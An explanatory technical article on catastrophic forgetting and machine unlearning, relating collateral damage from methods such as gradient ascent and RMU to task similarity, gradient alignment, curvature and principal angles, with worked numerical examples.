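# Task similarity, forgetting, and the side effects of machine unlearning

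## What forgetting, similarity and unlearning mean

Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of earlier abilities when a neural network trains on something new. Machine unlearning is the deliberate removal of chosen knowledge from a trained network. Most unlearning methods change the network's weights, usually by training it further, and this extra training can damage knowledge that nobody wanted to remove, just as training on a new task can damage performance on an old one. The amount of damage depends on how similar the new material is to the old, and "similar" can mean several things.

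### Two tasks, one network

Suppose an image classifier first learns to tell cats from horses (task A) and then ships from trucks (task B). In *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting*, Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu (2020) trained networks on sequences like this, using CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. Such a network passes a photograph's pixels through a series of layers, each of which combines its inputs using adjustable weights. The vector of numbers that a layer computes is the photograph's representation at that layer. The last layer, called the readout, turns the previous layer's representation into a probability for each class.

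Training needs a measure of error, the loss. For classifiers it is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the right class: 0.105 if "cat" gets a probability of 0.9, and 0.693 if it gets 0.5. The gradient of the loss lists, for every weight, how fast the loss rises as that weight increases. A gradient step moves all the weights a little in the opposite direction,

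$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta),$$

where $\theta$ stands for all the weights together, $L$ for the average loss over some examples and $\eta$ for the step size. Training repeats this step many times.

During task B the loss contains only ships and trucks. No term in it holds the answers about cats in place, although those answers depend on many of the same weights. Write $\theta_A$ for the weights after task A and $\theta_{AB}$ for the weights after task B as well. Forgetting is then a difference of losses on task A:

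$$F = L_A(\theta_{AB}) - L_A(\theta_A).$$

If the probability of "cat" for some photograph falls from 0.9 to 0.5, forgetting on that photograph is 0.693 − 0.105 = 0.588. $F$ is negative when learning the new task improves performance on the old one. Many papers instead report the fall in accuracy, which is easier to read but coarser. If the probability of "cat" falls only to 0.6, the loss rises from 0.105 to 0.511, but the answer is still correct and accuracy doesn't change.

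Interference is the change that an update for one task or example causes in the outputs for another. It can harm or help, and to a first approximation its size depends on how much the two examples' gradients overlap. Forgetting is the net effect of this interference over all the updates for task B.

Forgetting also depends on which parts of the network the tasks share. Ramasesh and colleagues describe the usual split of CIFAR-10, in which each task has five classes and its own readout on top of shared layers. In this split, training on task B doesn't change task A's readout, so all the forgetting comes from changes to the shared layers. When two tasks use the same output units, training on the second can also damage the readout.

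### Early history

In 1989 the psychologists McCloskey and Cohen showed how severe the problem could be in neural networks (then called connectionist networks). They taught a network the 17 addition facts that involve a one (1+1 to 9+1, and 1+2 to 1+9), then the 17 that involve a two. French (1999) reports in *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* that within one to five learning trials on the twos, correct answers on the ones fell from 100% to 20%. After five more trials they were at 1%, and by trial 15 the network got none right.

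People forget more gradually than this. French compares the result with an older experiment by Barnes and Underwood, whose subjects learned to pair nonsense syllables with adjectives (*dax* with *regal*, for instance) and then learned new adjectives for the same syllables. Their memory of the first list faded fairly gradually. When McCloskey and Cohen ran a version closer to that design on a network, it again lost the first list abruptly.

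A network that scores zero on old material may still retain some of it. The early studies counted a pattern as forgotten if the outputs strayed too far from the trained values. Hetherington and Seidenberg measured how long a network took to relearn the lost material, which was often very little time. Later work found cases of deeper loss, so French recommends no single measure. He reports that most discussions now use both measures.

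French attributes catastrophic forgetting largely to the overlap of internal representations. A network with one set of shared weights can generalise because similar inputs activate similar units, but new learning can change old answers through those same units. On this view, keeping every representation separate would reduce forgetting but also weaken generalisation, and French cites work in which sparser coding had both effects.

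According to the Skaggs–Robinson hypothesis about human memory, which Arnould, in *Skaggs-Robinson hypothesis*, traces to papers from 1925 and 1927, people retain a first lesson well when the second is nearly identical, badly when the two are moderately similar, and somewhat better again when they are quite different. Some simple network models also show a dip in retention at intermediate similarity. The hypothesis treats similarity as a single scale, but in 1949 Charles Osgood separated the similarity of cues from the similarity of responses. In a word-pair experiment, the second list can change the cue, the response or both. Osgood proposed that learning a new, unrelated response to an old cue harms the old memory. This harm should shrink and then turn into a benefit as the new response becomes more similar to the old one, and it should also disappear as the new cue becomes unrelated to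 the old one. Changing only the cue should do little harm however different the cues are, and should help when they are similar.

Antony, Romero and colleagues (2022) tested this proposal on 1,000 people in five experiments, reported in *Semantic relatedness retroactively boosts memory and promotes memory interdependence across episodes*. Each person learned 45 word pairs such as *sick–push*. In a second round, some pairs came back unchanged, and others had a new response (*sick–shove*), a new cue (*ill–push*) or both (*ill–shove*). Control pairs did not come back. When the words in the two rounds were closely related, later learning mostly helped people remember the original pairs, and on average it did not hurt memory for them in any condition. It did hurt memory when the researchers used words of widely varying relatedness and tested people after five minutes instead of 48 hours, but only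 for pairs whose old cue came back with a new response.

Antony and colleagues attribute the benefits to reminders. A related word brings the old pair to mind, and the learner rehearses it. A network that trains only on task B does no such rehearsal, so there is no reason to expect the human curve to apply to it unchanged. The distinction between cue and response still applies, because two tasks in a network can rely on the same features while requiring different outputs from them. A single number for "task similarity" does not distinguish shared features from shared outputs.

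### Removing knowledge on purpose

Unlearning starts from a model with weights $\theta_0$ and its training data $D$. The forget set $D_f$ contains the examples whose influence should go, and the retain set $D_r$ contains all the others. The retraining reference is the model that results from training again from scratch on $D_r$ alone. Since training involves chance, in the starting weights and the order of the examples, two retrainings give two different models. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, therefore define exact unlearning in terms of probability distributions: the unlearned model $\theta_u$ must have the same distribution as the retrained model $\theta_r$. Approximate unlearning tolerates a gap,

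$$\mathrm{Dist}\big(\mathcal{L}(\theta_u), \mathcal{L}(\theta_r)\big) \le \tau,$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ denotes a distribution and the distance may concern either the weights or the model's behaviour.

The reference also settles what counts as collateral damage, the loss of knowledge that unlearning should have left intact. For examples outside the forget set,

$$L(\theta_u) - L(\theta_0) = \big[L(\theta_u) - L(\theta_r)\big] + \big[L(\theta_r) - L(\theta_0)\big].$$

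The left side is forgetting as defined above. The last bracket is the change that retraining without the deleted data would have caused anyway. For example, a classifier that never saw a tabby may well be slightly worse at other cats. Only the middle bracket is collateral damage, and *Forgetting Has Neighbors* (Dolgova and Stich, 2026) measures this gap for individual examples. For large language models, the gap usually can't be measured. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) points out that full retraining is generally infeasible at that scale, and that outside auditors cannot access proprietary training data. Studies of language models therefore often compare the unlearned model with the original one, so their figures combine both brackets.

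Privacy law is one reason for removal. Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, *Right to erasure ('right to be forgotten')*, lets people require an organisation to erase their personal data "without undue delay" if one of several grounds applies. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) said in February 2026 that this is one of the rights people exercise most often under the regulation. Deleting a row from a database is simple, but a model may have memorised the row. The EDPB's *Effective implementation of data subjects' rights* (2025) describes the techniques for removing it from a model as early-stage research. Copyright disputes lead to similar demands.

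Safety is the other main reason for unlearning. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) introduced multiple-choice questions as a proxy for hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and computer security, and a method for removing that knowledge. The aim was a model that could no longer explain how to synthesise anthrax but could still explain how to culture yeast. Here there is no list of training documents to delete. Yoon and colleagues conclude that WMDP measures whether a capability has been suppressed, and they want to reserve the word "unlearning" for cases with a definite forget set and a retraining reference. Much of the literature uses the word for both. The distinction matters in practice because a model can stop giving an answer without losing the knowledge behind it. Yoon and colleagues cite studies in which a little further fine-tuning brought back supposedly forgotten material, much as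 Hetherington and Seidenberg's networks quickly relearned their lost patterns.

Developers often cannot store or access the whole retain set, so they train on a stand-in. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) combines text close to the forget set, such as harmless academic writing when the target is hazardous science, with general text from Wikipedia. Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026) stress in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* that the target may be a handful of facts, whereas the knowledge to keep is every other fact in the model. They argue that the choice of retain examples in effect decides what the model forgets. Training does not directly protect a fact close to the target if nobody put it in the retain set.

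### The standard methods

Gradient ascent reverses training by taking steps that raise the loss on the forget examples, $\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \eta\,\nabla \ell(\theta_t; x_f, y_f)$, until the model gives its old answers a low probability. The usual loss has no upper limit, so the result depends heavily on when the developer stops. In a language model, much of the forget text is ordinary words unrelated to the target, and Qiu and colleagues note that raising the loss on all of them often impairs general ability. A popular variant, negative preference optimisation (NPO), uses a reference model to limit how far the weights move.

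Random labelling still uses ordinary gradient descent but changes the labels of the forget examples. In the version that Dolgova and Stich analyse, each forget example gets a new random label at every step, which pushes the model towards giving every class equal probability. This resembles Barnes and Underwood's second list, which paired old cues with new responses.

Retain-set fine-tuning continues normal training on the examples the model should retain. Used alone, it relies on the model gradually forgetting examples it is no longer trained on. More often, it is used to repair the damage another method causes. NegGrad+, one of the methods compared in *An Illusion of Unlearning?* (2026), raises the loss on forget examples and lowers it on retain examples. Qiu and colleagues report that most unlearning methods for language models now include some retain term.

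RMU, short for representation misdirection for unlearning, is the method from *The WMDP Benchmark*. It acts on a hidden layer and leaves the outputs to follow. With $M_\theta(x)$ for the layer's activations, $M_0(x)$ for those of the original model and $u$ for a fixed random direction, it minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x_f}\big\|M_\theta(x_f) - c\,u\big\|^2 + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x_r}\big\|M_\theta(x_r) - M_0(x_r)\big\|^2.$$

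The left term pushes the activations for hazardous text towards a meaningless vector of length $c$. The right term keeps the activations for harmless text where they were, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms. It was enough to compute this loss at one layer and update only that layer and the two before it.

Each of these procedures amounts to a new task B. When the procedure targets the forget set directly, the inputs of task B come from what the model already knows, and the new requirement contradicts the old one. This conflict is intended for the forget examples, but other examples may use the same weights and features and be affected too.

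### Four kinds of similarity

Input similarity compares the raw data, pixel by pixel or word by word. It can be misleading. The words *sick* and *ill* have similar meanings but share only one letter, and two photographs of the same cat against different backgrounds may have few pixels in common.

Feature similarity compares representations to measure how much two examples or tasks use the same internal directions. For two examples, the usual measure is the cosine of the angle between their activation vectors, which is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are orthogonal. Dolgova and Stich score each retained example by its cosine with the average representation of the forget set. A whole task occupies a subspace of many directions, so tasks can be compared using the principal angles between their subspaces. The angle is 0° for a direction that both subspaces contain and 90°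 for a direction in one that is orthogonal to the other. Feature similarity depends on the trained network as well as the data. Ramasesh and colleagues found that it depends on what the network had to distinguish earlier, so ships and cats can be similar in one network and dissimilar in another. Researchers call forget and retain data entangled in a model when the two share representations or parameters.

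Readout similarity concerns the outputs that two tasks require from the same features. Training on task A's data a second time gives complete feature overlap but causes no forgetting, because the second round continues the first. Ramasesh and colleagues use this case to show that overlap alone is not sufficient for forgetting. In their simplified model, where only the readout changes during the second task, some overlap is still necessary for forgetting.

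Gradient alignment, the inner product or cosine between two loss gradients, depends on both features and required outputs. For example, suppose we compute two gradients for the same photograph in a two-class classifier. If the label is "cat" both times, the gradients are identical and their cosine is 1. If the second label is "horse", the input and the representation are the same, but the gradients point in opposite directions and their cosine is −1. Some unlearning methods in Qiu and colleagues' survey use the cosine between forget and retain gradients to choose which weights to change. Gradient alignment has the advantage as a predictor that it describes the actual update, but it does so only at the current weights and can change during training. Feature similarity, by contrast, can be measured in the original model before choosing how to unlearn.

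These measures would have little practical use if damage to a model were uniform or random. The question is therefore which knowledge a network loses when it learns something new or unlearns something old, and whether the loss can be predicted from measurements made beforehand.

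## How training on one task changes the answers on another

Training on task B can affect task A only by changing weights that A also depends on. For a single small step, calculus gives the effect directly. Write $g_A$ and $g_B$ for the gradients of the two losses at the current weights. A step for task B moves the weights by $-\eta g_B$, and a second-order Taylor expansion gives the resulting change in A's loss:

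$$\Delta L_A \approx -\eta\, g_A\cdot g_B + \tfrac{1}{2}\eta^2\, g_B^\top H_A\, g_B .$$

The matrix $H_A$, the Hessian of A's loss, holds its second derivatives, which describe how A's gradient changes as the weights move.

The first term is the slope term. If the two gradients point in broadly the same direction, their inner product is positive and a step that lowers B's loss also lowers A's, but if they point in opposite directions, the step raises A's loss. The second term, the curvature term, measures how sharply A's loss bends along B's step, and it is positive or zero near a minimum of A's loss. The slope term is proportional to the step size, and the curvature term is proportional to the square of the step size.

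Consider a network with two weights and the loss $L_A = \tfrac12(4\theta_1^2 + \theta_2^2)$. At the point $(0.25, 2)$, task A's gradient is $g_A = (1, 2)$. Suppose task B's gradient there is $g_B = (3, -1)$. The inner product is $1\cdot 3 + 2\cdot(-1) = 1$, so the gradients are positively aligned, and with $\eta = 0.1$ the slope term is −0.1. The Hessian of $L_A$ is diagonal with entries 4 and 1, so the curvature term is $\tfrac12 \cdot 0.01 \cdot (4\cdot 9 + 1\cdot 1) = 0.185$. The two terms sum to +0.085, so task A's loss rises from 2.125 to 2.21 despite the positive alignment. With $\eta = 0.01$, the sum is about −0.008 and task A's loss falls. The terms cancel at $\eta = 2/37$, or about 0.054.

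### The sign under unlearning

Gradient ascent on the forget set moves the weights by $+\eta g_f$ instead. With $g_r$ and $H_r$ for the gradient and Hessian of the retain loss,

$$\Delta L_r \approx +\eta\, g_r\cdot g_f + \tfrac{1}{2}\eta^2\, g_f^\top H_r\, g_f .$$

Gradient ascent reverses the sign of the slope term but not the curvature term, so positive alignment helps in ordinary training and harms under ascent. With the example vectors, ascent raises the retain loss by 0.1 + 0.185 = 0.285. *Retain-Neutral Surrogates for Min-Max Unlearning* (2026) gives the same condition for harm, showing that the standard step that raises the forget loss also raises the retain loss to first order whenever the cosine between the two gradients is positive. Random labelling uses descent, so it follows the original formula, with $g_B$ as the gradient for the new labels.

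A better-chosen update than plain gradient ascent can do less damage to the retain data, but gradient alignment still limits the improvement. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *How Hard Can It Be?*, consider all small updates that raise the forget loss by a required amount and ask which raises the retain loss least. To first order, with gradient lengths held fixed, this minimum increase never falls as the inner product $g_r \cdot g_f$ rises. In the extreme case where the forget and retain sets are identical, any update that raises one loss also raises the other.

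### Why a well-learned task still suffers

When training on task A has converged, its gradient is close to zero and the slope term nearly vanishes, but training on task B can still raise A's loss. If the two-weight network starts at A's minimum, $(0, 0)$, the same step for task B moves it to $(-0.3, 0.1)$, and A's loss rises from 0 to 0.185, entirely because of curvature. The increase depends on the step's direction as well as its length. A gradient of $(-1, 3)$ has the same length as $(3, -1)$ but moves the weights mostly along the flatter axis, so A's loss rises to only 0.065.

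The same reasoning covers a whole period of training if the total displacement of the weights, $\Delta$, takes the place of the single step:

$$F \approx g_A\cdot\Delta + \tfrac12 \Delta^\top H_A \Delta .$$

*Understanding the Role of Training Regimes in Continual Learning* (2020) drops the slope term and bounds forgetting by $\tfrac12\lambda_{\max}\|\Delta\|^2$, where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest curvature in any direction and $\|\Delta\|$ is the distance moved. In the example, the bound is 0.2 for both steps, which is close to the actual forgetting for the first and three times too high for the second. *Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting* (2024) applies such a bound to language models and finds lower curvature after training on SaferDialogues, a safety dataset. The models also forgot SaferDialogues less than other safety tasks.

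*Does Learning Order Explain Forgetting?* (Kwapong, 2026) measured the slope and curvature terms separately in small networks, 20 steps into task B. The tasks were two-class problems from standard image collections, such as telling one handwritten digit from another. In the three set-ups where the networks had learned task A well (97–99% average accuracy), A's leftover gradient was only 2–7% as long as B's. Curvature made up 65–75% of the combined size of the two terms when each task had its own outputs, and about 90% when the tasks shared outputs and forgetting was much faster. The slope term's share is larger than such a small gradient might suggest because the weights had not yet moved far, and the slope term is larger relative to curvature over short distances.

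A fourth network reached only 78% accuracy on its tasks. With separate outputs, A's leftover gradient was 94% as long as B's, and the slope term accounted for 57% of the total. The rule that damage comes mainly from curvature therefore depends on task A having been learned properly.

The rule applies naturally to language models, since developers usually pretrain them for a very large number of steps. Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, tested it by changing the curvature. They pretrained some models with a method that favours flat regions of the loss, then fine-tuned these and ordinary models on new material. When two 60-million-parameter models had learned computer code equally well, the loss on the pretraining data had risen by 0.1 in the flatter model and 0.5 in the ordinary one. The flatter models also had lower curvature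 along the direction in which fine-tuning moved them. In a model with a billion parameters, a short phase of pretraining with this method reduced forgetting by 31% after fine-tuning on mathematics, but not after fine-tuning on music data.

The curvature term also limits gradient projection, because making an update orthogonal to a protected gradient removes only the slope term. *Machine Unlearning under Retain-Forget Entanglement* (2026) works through a case where the first-order change in a loss is zero and the remaining change is of order $\eta^2$.

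### Linear regression, where curvature is a change in outputs

In linear regression the curvature term has a simple meaning. Evron, Moroshko and colleagues (2022), in *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?*, study models with more weights than are needed to fit each task exactly. Let the rows of $X_A$ be task A's inputs and $y_A$ the correct outputs. After training on task A the weights $w_A$ satisfy $X_A w_A = y_A$, so the loss is zero. After training on task B as well, it is

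$$L_A(w_{AB}) = \|X_A w_{AB} - y_A\|^2 = \|X_A (w_{AB} - w_A)\|^2 .$$

The right-hand side is the squared size of the change in outputs on A's inputs. It also exactly equals the curvature term, $\tfrac12\Delta^\top H_A\Delta$, however far the weights move, because the Hessian of this loss is $2X_A^\top X_A$. The weights can move a long way without raising the loss on A if they move only in directions orthogonal to A's inputs.

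Gradient descent does not choose its direction with task A in mind. Starting from $w_A$, it converges to the nearest weights that fit task B:

$$w_{AB} = w_A + X_B^{+}(y_B - X_B w_A),$$

where $X_B^{+}$ is the pseudo-inverse of B's input matrix. The bracket contains the errors that the model makes on task B before training on it. The pseudo-inverse turns those errors into a movement of the weights within the directions that B's inputs span. Forgetting requires both an error on task B to correct and some overlap between B's inputs and A's.

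### From errors on B to outputs on A

The same two ingredients appear in any network, once we follow outputs instead of losses. Take a network with one output $f(x)$, and let $e(x')$ be the derivative of the loss with respect to the output on a training example $x'$. For half the squared error this is simply the prediction minus the target, so it is fair to call it the error. B's gradient is the sum over its examples of $e(x')\,\nabla f(x')$. (If the loss is an average, the sum changes only by a constant, which $\eta$ can absorb.) A step against this gradient changes the output at another input $x$ by approximately

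$$\Delta f(x) \approx -\eta \sum_{x'\in B} \Theta(x,x')\, e(x'), \qquad \Theta(x,x') = \nabla f(x)\cdot\nabla f(x').$$

The function $\Theta$ is the empirical neural tangent kernel, which measures how similarly the outputs at $x$ and $x'$ depend on the weights. Each training example changes the output at $x$ in proportion to its error times its kernel similarity to $x$.

The kernel also shows what gradient alignment is made of. For losses summed over examples,

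$$g_A\cdot g_B = \sum_{x\in A}\sum_{x'\in B} e(x)\,\Theta(x,x')\,e(x').$$

Shared features make $\Theta$ large, and the errors determine whether this helps or harms. When the kernel value is positive, two examples help each other if their outputs need to move in the same direction and harm each other if the directions are opposite. If the network already fits task A, every $e(x)$ on A's inputs is zero, and so is the inner product. The outputs on those inputs still change, because $\Delta f(x)$ depends only on the errors of task B. Forgetting a well-learned task is therefore a second-order effect in the loss but first-order in the outputs.

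*Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2025) uses a similar decomposition for language models to trace how training on one response affects others. In the notation of *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), one training step on an example changes the next-token log-probabilities at another input by $-\eta\,\mathcal{A}\,\mathcal{K}\,\mathcal{G}$, plus a remainder of order $\eta^2$. Here $\mathcal{G}$ is the error on the training example, with one number per token in the vocabulary. $\mathcal{K}$ is the kernel, listed as the "similarity term" in Ren's thesis, *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025). $\mathcal{A}$ converts changes in the raw scores into changes in log-probability. This conversion is needed because probabilities must sum to one, so lowering one token's score makes the others more likely even if their own scores don't change.

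### The frozen-feature model

In a deep network the kernel involves every layer and is hard to reason about. Ramasesh and colleagues simplify it. They train the whole network on task A, then freeze everything except the last layer while training on task B. Their image experiments motivated this choice, since most of the forgetting came from the layers nearest the output. The network's output is then a weighted sum of $p$ fixed features,

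$$f(x) = \sum_{\mu=1}^{p} \theta_\mu\, g_\mu(x),$$

and only the weights $\theta_\mu$ change. The gradient of the output with respect to these weights is the feature vector itself, so the kernel is an inner product of representations, $\Theta(x,x') = \sum_\mu g_\mu(x)\,g_\mu(x')$. It stays constant throughout task B, and the formula for $\Delta f(x)$ becomes exact at every step.

Suppose a cat photograph from task A has features $(1, 2, 0)$, and task B contains a ship with features $(2, 0, 1)$ and a truck with features $(0, 1, 3)$. The cat's overlap with each is 2. If the ship's output is 0.5 too low and the truck's is 0.3 too high, one step with $\eta = 0.1$ changes the cat's output by $-0.1\,(2\cdot(-0.5) + 2\cdot 0.3) = 0.04$.

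Lemma 1 of the paper puts a limit on this change. Collect the overlaps between $x$ and all of B's training inputs into a vector $\vec\Theta(x)$, and the corresponding errors into a vector $\partial\vec L/\partial f$. Then

$$|\Delta f(x)| \le \eta\,\big\|\vec\Theta(x)\big\|\,\Big\|\frac{\partial \vec L}{\partial f}\Big\| .$$

This is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality applied to the sum. In the example, the limit is about 0.165, four times the actual change. If the features of $x$ are orthogonal to those of every example in task B, the limit is zero at every step, and the answer at $x$ never changes. So forgetting in this model requires some overlap. Ramasesh and colleagues illustrate this by rotating B's features until they are orthogonal to A's. The last-layer weights then change substantially during task B, but the predictions on task A stay constant. How far the weights move is therefore a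 poor guide to forgetting unless we also know the direction.

Overlap alone does not guarantee that the output changes, as in the case of training twice on the same data. Pushes from different examples can also cancel. If the truck's output in the example were 0.5 too high, its push on the cat would cancel the ship's exactly. When the output does change, the change may help by raising the score of the correct answer.

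When each task has its own readout, another factor appears. Ramasesh and colleagues add a trainable layer between the frozen features and the two readouts, train the second readout first, and then freeze it. With one output per task and readout vectors $h^{(1)}$ and $h^{(2)}$, the change in task A's output is

$$\Delta f^{(1)}(x) = -\eta\,\big(h^{(1)}\cdot h^{(2)}\big)\sum_{x'\in B}\Theta(x,x')\,e(x').$$

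Orthogonal readouts would protect task A even if the features overlapped completely.

These formulas describe one step, during which B's errors are fixed. Over many steps the errors shrink, and correcting one example partly corrects others. Hidekel and Raviv (2026), in *Catastrophic Forgetting is Low-Rank*, give the total change once training on task B has converged:

$$\Delta f_A = -K_{AB}\,(K_{BB} + \lambda I)^{-1}\, r_B .$$

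Here $r_B$ holds the errors on task B before training starts, $K_{AB}$ the kernel values between A's and B's inputs, and $K_{BB}$ those among B's inputs. The inverse accounts for redundancy, so two near-duplicate examples do not have twice the effect of one. The constant $\lambda$ sets a penalty for moving away from A's weights and is zero in ordinary training. The formula is exact with frozen features, a linear last layer and squared error. Hidekel and Raviv checked it with three pretrained image networks. The predicted and actual changes pointed in almost the same direction, with a cosine of about 0.994 for one network and above 0.9999 for the other two.

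They also tested how much the errors matter in a small network learning handwritten digits. Measured by squared size, one direction out of 500 accounted for 78% of the actual change in task A's outputs, and four accounted for 90%. When they fed random errors of the same total size through the same kernels, it took 217 directions to account for 90% of the predicted change. Measuring overlap alone would not have shown which answers would change.

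### Where the account breaks

The expansion is reliable only near the weights where its gradient and Hessian were computed. Watts and colleagues compared the curvature term with the actual rise in pretraining loss for their 60-million-parameter models. The two agreed closely at small fine-tuning learning rates, but the term increasingly overestimated the rise at larger ones. The fit was also worse after longer pretraining, so for these models the term is more useful as a rough upper limit than as a forecast.

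Kwapong met the same problem when trying to predict forgetting early in task B without A's data. At the end of task A, the method stored A's gradient and the 20 directions in which A's loss curved most, then combined them with measurements from task B to produce a score. On photographs represented by frozen pretrained features, the score had a rank correlation of 0.76 with the final damage when forgetting was slow, but only 0.46 when it was fast. Recomputing A's part of the score at the current weights raised the fast-forgetting correlation to 0.81, while storing 50 or 100 directions instead of 20 barely helped. The stored information was detailed enough, but the weights had moved too far from where it was measured.

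A different error arises because the kernel depends on the network's internal representations, which ordinary training alters. *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) notes that the kernel stays nearly fixed in very wide networks with suitable starting weights and small learning rates, and cites Ren and Sutherland's finding that the relative influence of one example on another stays roughly stable when a language model is fine-tuned. In smaller networks, the kernel can change considerably. Hidekel and Raviv tracked the directions in which the first task's outputs were most easily moved. After four more tasks, these directions had rotated by an average of 26° on digits and 34° in a convolutional network on CIFAR-10. The total size of $K_{AB}$ before training predicted the ranking of later forgetting well on digits (correlation 0.88), but only weakly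 on CIFAR-10 (0.36).

The third difficulty is that the analysis so far assumes the weights move along $-g_B$, but most large models are trained with Adam or a variant, which divides each component of the gradient by a running estimate of its typical size. On the first step, this leaves little more than the sign of each component. In the two-weight example, $g_B = (3, -1)$ becomes $(1, -1)$, and its inner product with $g_A = (1, 2)$ changes from +1 to −1. To first order, a step that would have helped task A now harms it. The rescaling can also turn an update that was orthogonal to A's features into one that is not, so the guarantee of no forgetting without overlap holds for plain gradient descent but not for Adam. Weight decay, which shrinks all the weights a little at each step, also breaks this guarantee.

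The remedy is to use the actual displacement of the weights, because A's loss depends on where the weights end up, whichever optimiser took them there. *Why Zeroth-Order Adaptation May Forget Less* (2026) bases its comparison of training methods on this point. Watts and colleagues used the actual displacement in their test, inserting the one produced by AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay, into the curvature term. However, the actual displacement is known only after training, whereas the gradients are available beforehand.

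## Why partly similar tasks can interfere most in linear models

In linear regression, the inputs and targets of the two tasks exactly determine the displacement of the weights, so we can work out how forgetting depends on similarity. Evron and colleagues do this while also assuming that some weight vector $w^*$ fits both tasks perfectly. The tasks then never contradict each other, and a model trained on both together would forget nothing.

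### Learning as projection

The weight vectors that fit task B form a flat set, such as a line or a plane, called B's solution space, and the update rule from the previous section moves the weights to the nearest point in it. Since B's targets are now $X_B w^*$, the rule becomes

$$w_{AB} - w^* = P_B\,(w_A - w^*), \qquad P_B = I - X_B^{+}X_B .$$

The orthogonal projection $P_B$ removes the part of the remaining error $w_A - w^*$ that affects the outputs on B's inputs and leaves the rest unchanged. A model that starts at zero and trains on A and then B ends with the error $-P_BP_Aw^*$, so its loss on A is $\|X_AP_BP_Aw^*\|^2$.

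A projection never lengthens a vector, so each task either brings the weights closer to $w^*$ or leaves them at the same distance. The loss on A can still rise. After training on A, the remaining error lies entirely in directions that don't affect A's outputs. The projection for B shortens this error but also turns it, so part of it may then point in a direction that does affect A's outputs.

A model with two weights shows how this depends on the angle between the inputs. Let task A consist of the input $(1, 0)$ with target 0, and task B of the input $(\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$ with target $\sin\theta$. The weights $(0, 1)$ fit both. A model that starts at $(0, 0)$ already gets A right. On B it outputs 0, so its error has size $\sin\theta$, and gradient descent corrects this by moving the weights a distance $\sin\theta$ along B's input. A's output changes from 0 to $\sin\theta\cos\theta$,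 which gives

$$F = \sin^2\theta\,\cos^2\theta .$$

The factor $\sin^2\theta$ is the squared error that training on B corrects, and $\cos^2\theta$ is the squared overlap, which determines how much of the correction carries over to A. Before squaring, the error at 10° is only 0.17, but 98% of the correction carries over, so A's output changes by 0.17. At 80° the error is 0.98 and 17% of the correction carries over, so A's output changes by the same amount. At 45° the error and the overlap are both about 0.71, and A's output changes by 0.5.

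### Principal angles

Tasks whose inputs span many directions have several principal angles between them. The first is the smallest angle between any direction in A's span and any direction in B's. The second is the smallest angle between directions orthogonal to those already chosen from their own spans, and so on until the smaller span has no directions left. For two planes in three-dimensional space that cross along a line, the first principal angle is 0° and the second is the angle at which the planes meet. If the columns of $Q_A$ and $Q_B$ are orthonormal bases for the two spans, the singular values of $Q_A^\top Q_B$ are the cosines of the principal angles.

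Evron and colleagues prove that training on B causes no forgetting of A, whatever jointly solvable targets the tasks have, exactly when every principal angle is 0° or 90°. This condition holds when the tasks are orthogonal or when one task's span contains the other's. If A's span contains B's, a model that has learned A already fits B. In the opposite case, fitting B also keeps A's outputs correct.

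For other angles, they prove an upper bound on the average loss over the two tasks:

$$F_{\text{avg}} \le \tfrac12 \max_i\, \cos^2\theta_i\,(1-\cos^2\theta_i).$$

The factor ½ appears because the loss on B is zero after training on B. The bound assumes that $w^*$ has length at most 1 and that no input matrix stretches a vector. The two-weight example reaches the bound, so it is tight. The bound is about 0.015 at 10°, 0.125 at 45° and 0.015 again at 80°.

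The bound depends on the worst single angle, so two pairs of tasks with the same average similarity can cause different amounts of forgetting. Suppose one pair has principal angles of 0° and 90°, and another has two angles of 45°. The mean squared cosine is ½ for both. The first pair shares one direction completely and has no overlap in the other, so it causes no forgetting in this model. The second pair overlaps partly in both directions, and its forgetting can reach the maximum.

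### Repeating the tasks

The 45° peak holds for a learner that sees each task once. If training alternates between A and B for $k$ runs in total, ending with B, the bound becomes

$$F_{\text{avg}} \le \tfrac12 \max_i\, (\cos^2\theta_i)^{k-1}(1-\cos^2\theta_i).$$

For a single angle, this gives the following values:

| Angle | One round ($k=2$) | Two rounds ($k=4$) | Five rounds ($k=10$) |
|---|---|---|---|
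| 10° | 0.015 | 0.014 | 0.011 |
| 30° | 0.094 | 0.053 | 0.009 |
| 45° | 0.125 | 0.031 | 0.0005 |
| 80° | 0.015 | 0.00001 | almost 0 |

After the first run, each further run multiplies the remaining error by $\cos\theta$. At 45° the error shrinks quickly, but at 10° it loses only 1.5% of its length per run. After $k$ runs, the angle that causes the most forgetting satisfies $\sin^2\theta = 1/k$. With two runs per round, this angle is 45° after one round, 30° after two and about 18° after five, and it approaches zero with more rounds.

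Slow progress at small angles causes limited forgetting because weights that fit one of two nearly aligned tasks almost fit the other. When the angle is tiny, the weights can take arbitrarily long to reach $w^*$, but the forgetting for any pair of tasks is at most about $1/(2e(k-1))$, where $e \approx 2.718$.

### The disagreement about alignment

*A Theoretical Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting through the NTK Overlap Matrix* (Doan, Abbana Bennani and colleagues, 2021) concluded that forgetting increases as two tasks become more aligned. The paper measured alignment with an overlap matrix built from the features of the neural tangent kernel, the similarity measure introduced in the previous section. In the linear case, the entries of this matrix are cosines of principal angles.

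Evron and colleagues reply that the two papers agree on the exact expression for forgetting, apart from a factor of ½, when there are two tasks and no regularisation. The conclusions differ because Doan and colleagues go on to replace the expression with a looser upper bound. In the notation used here, for a model that starts at zero, the bound is

$$F_{\text{avg}} \le \tfrac12\,\|X_A\|^2\,\cos^2\theta_{\min}\,\|P_A w^*\|^2 ,$$

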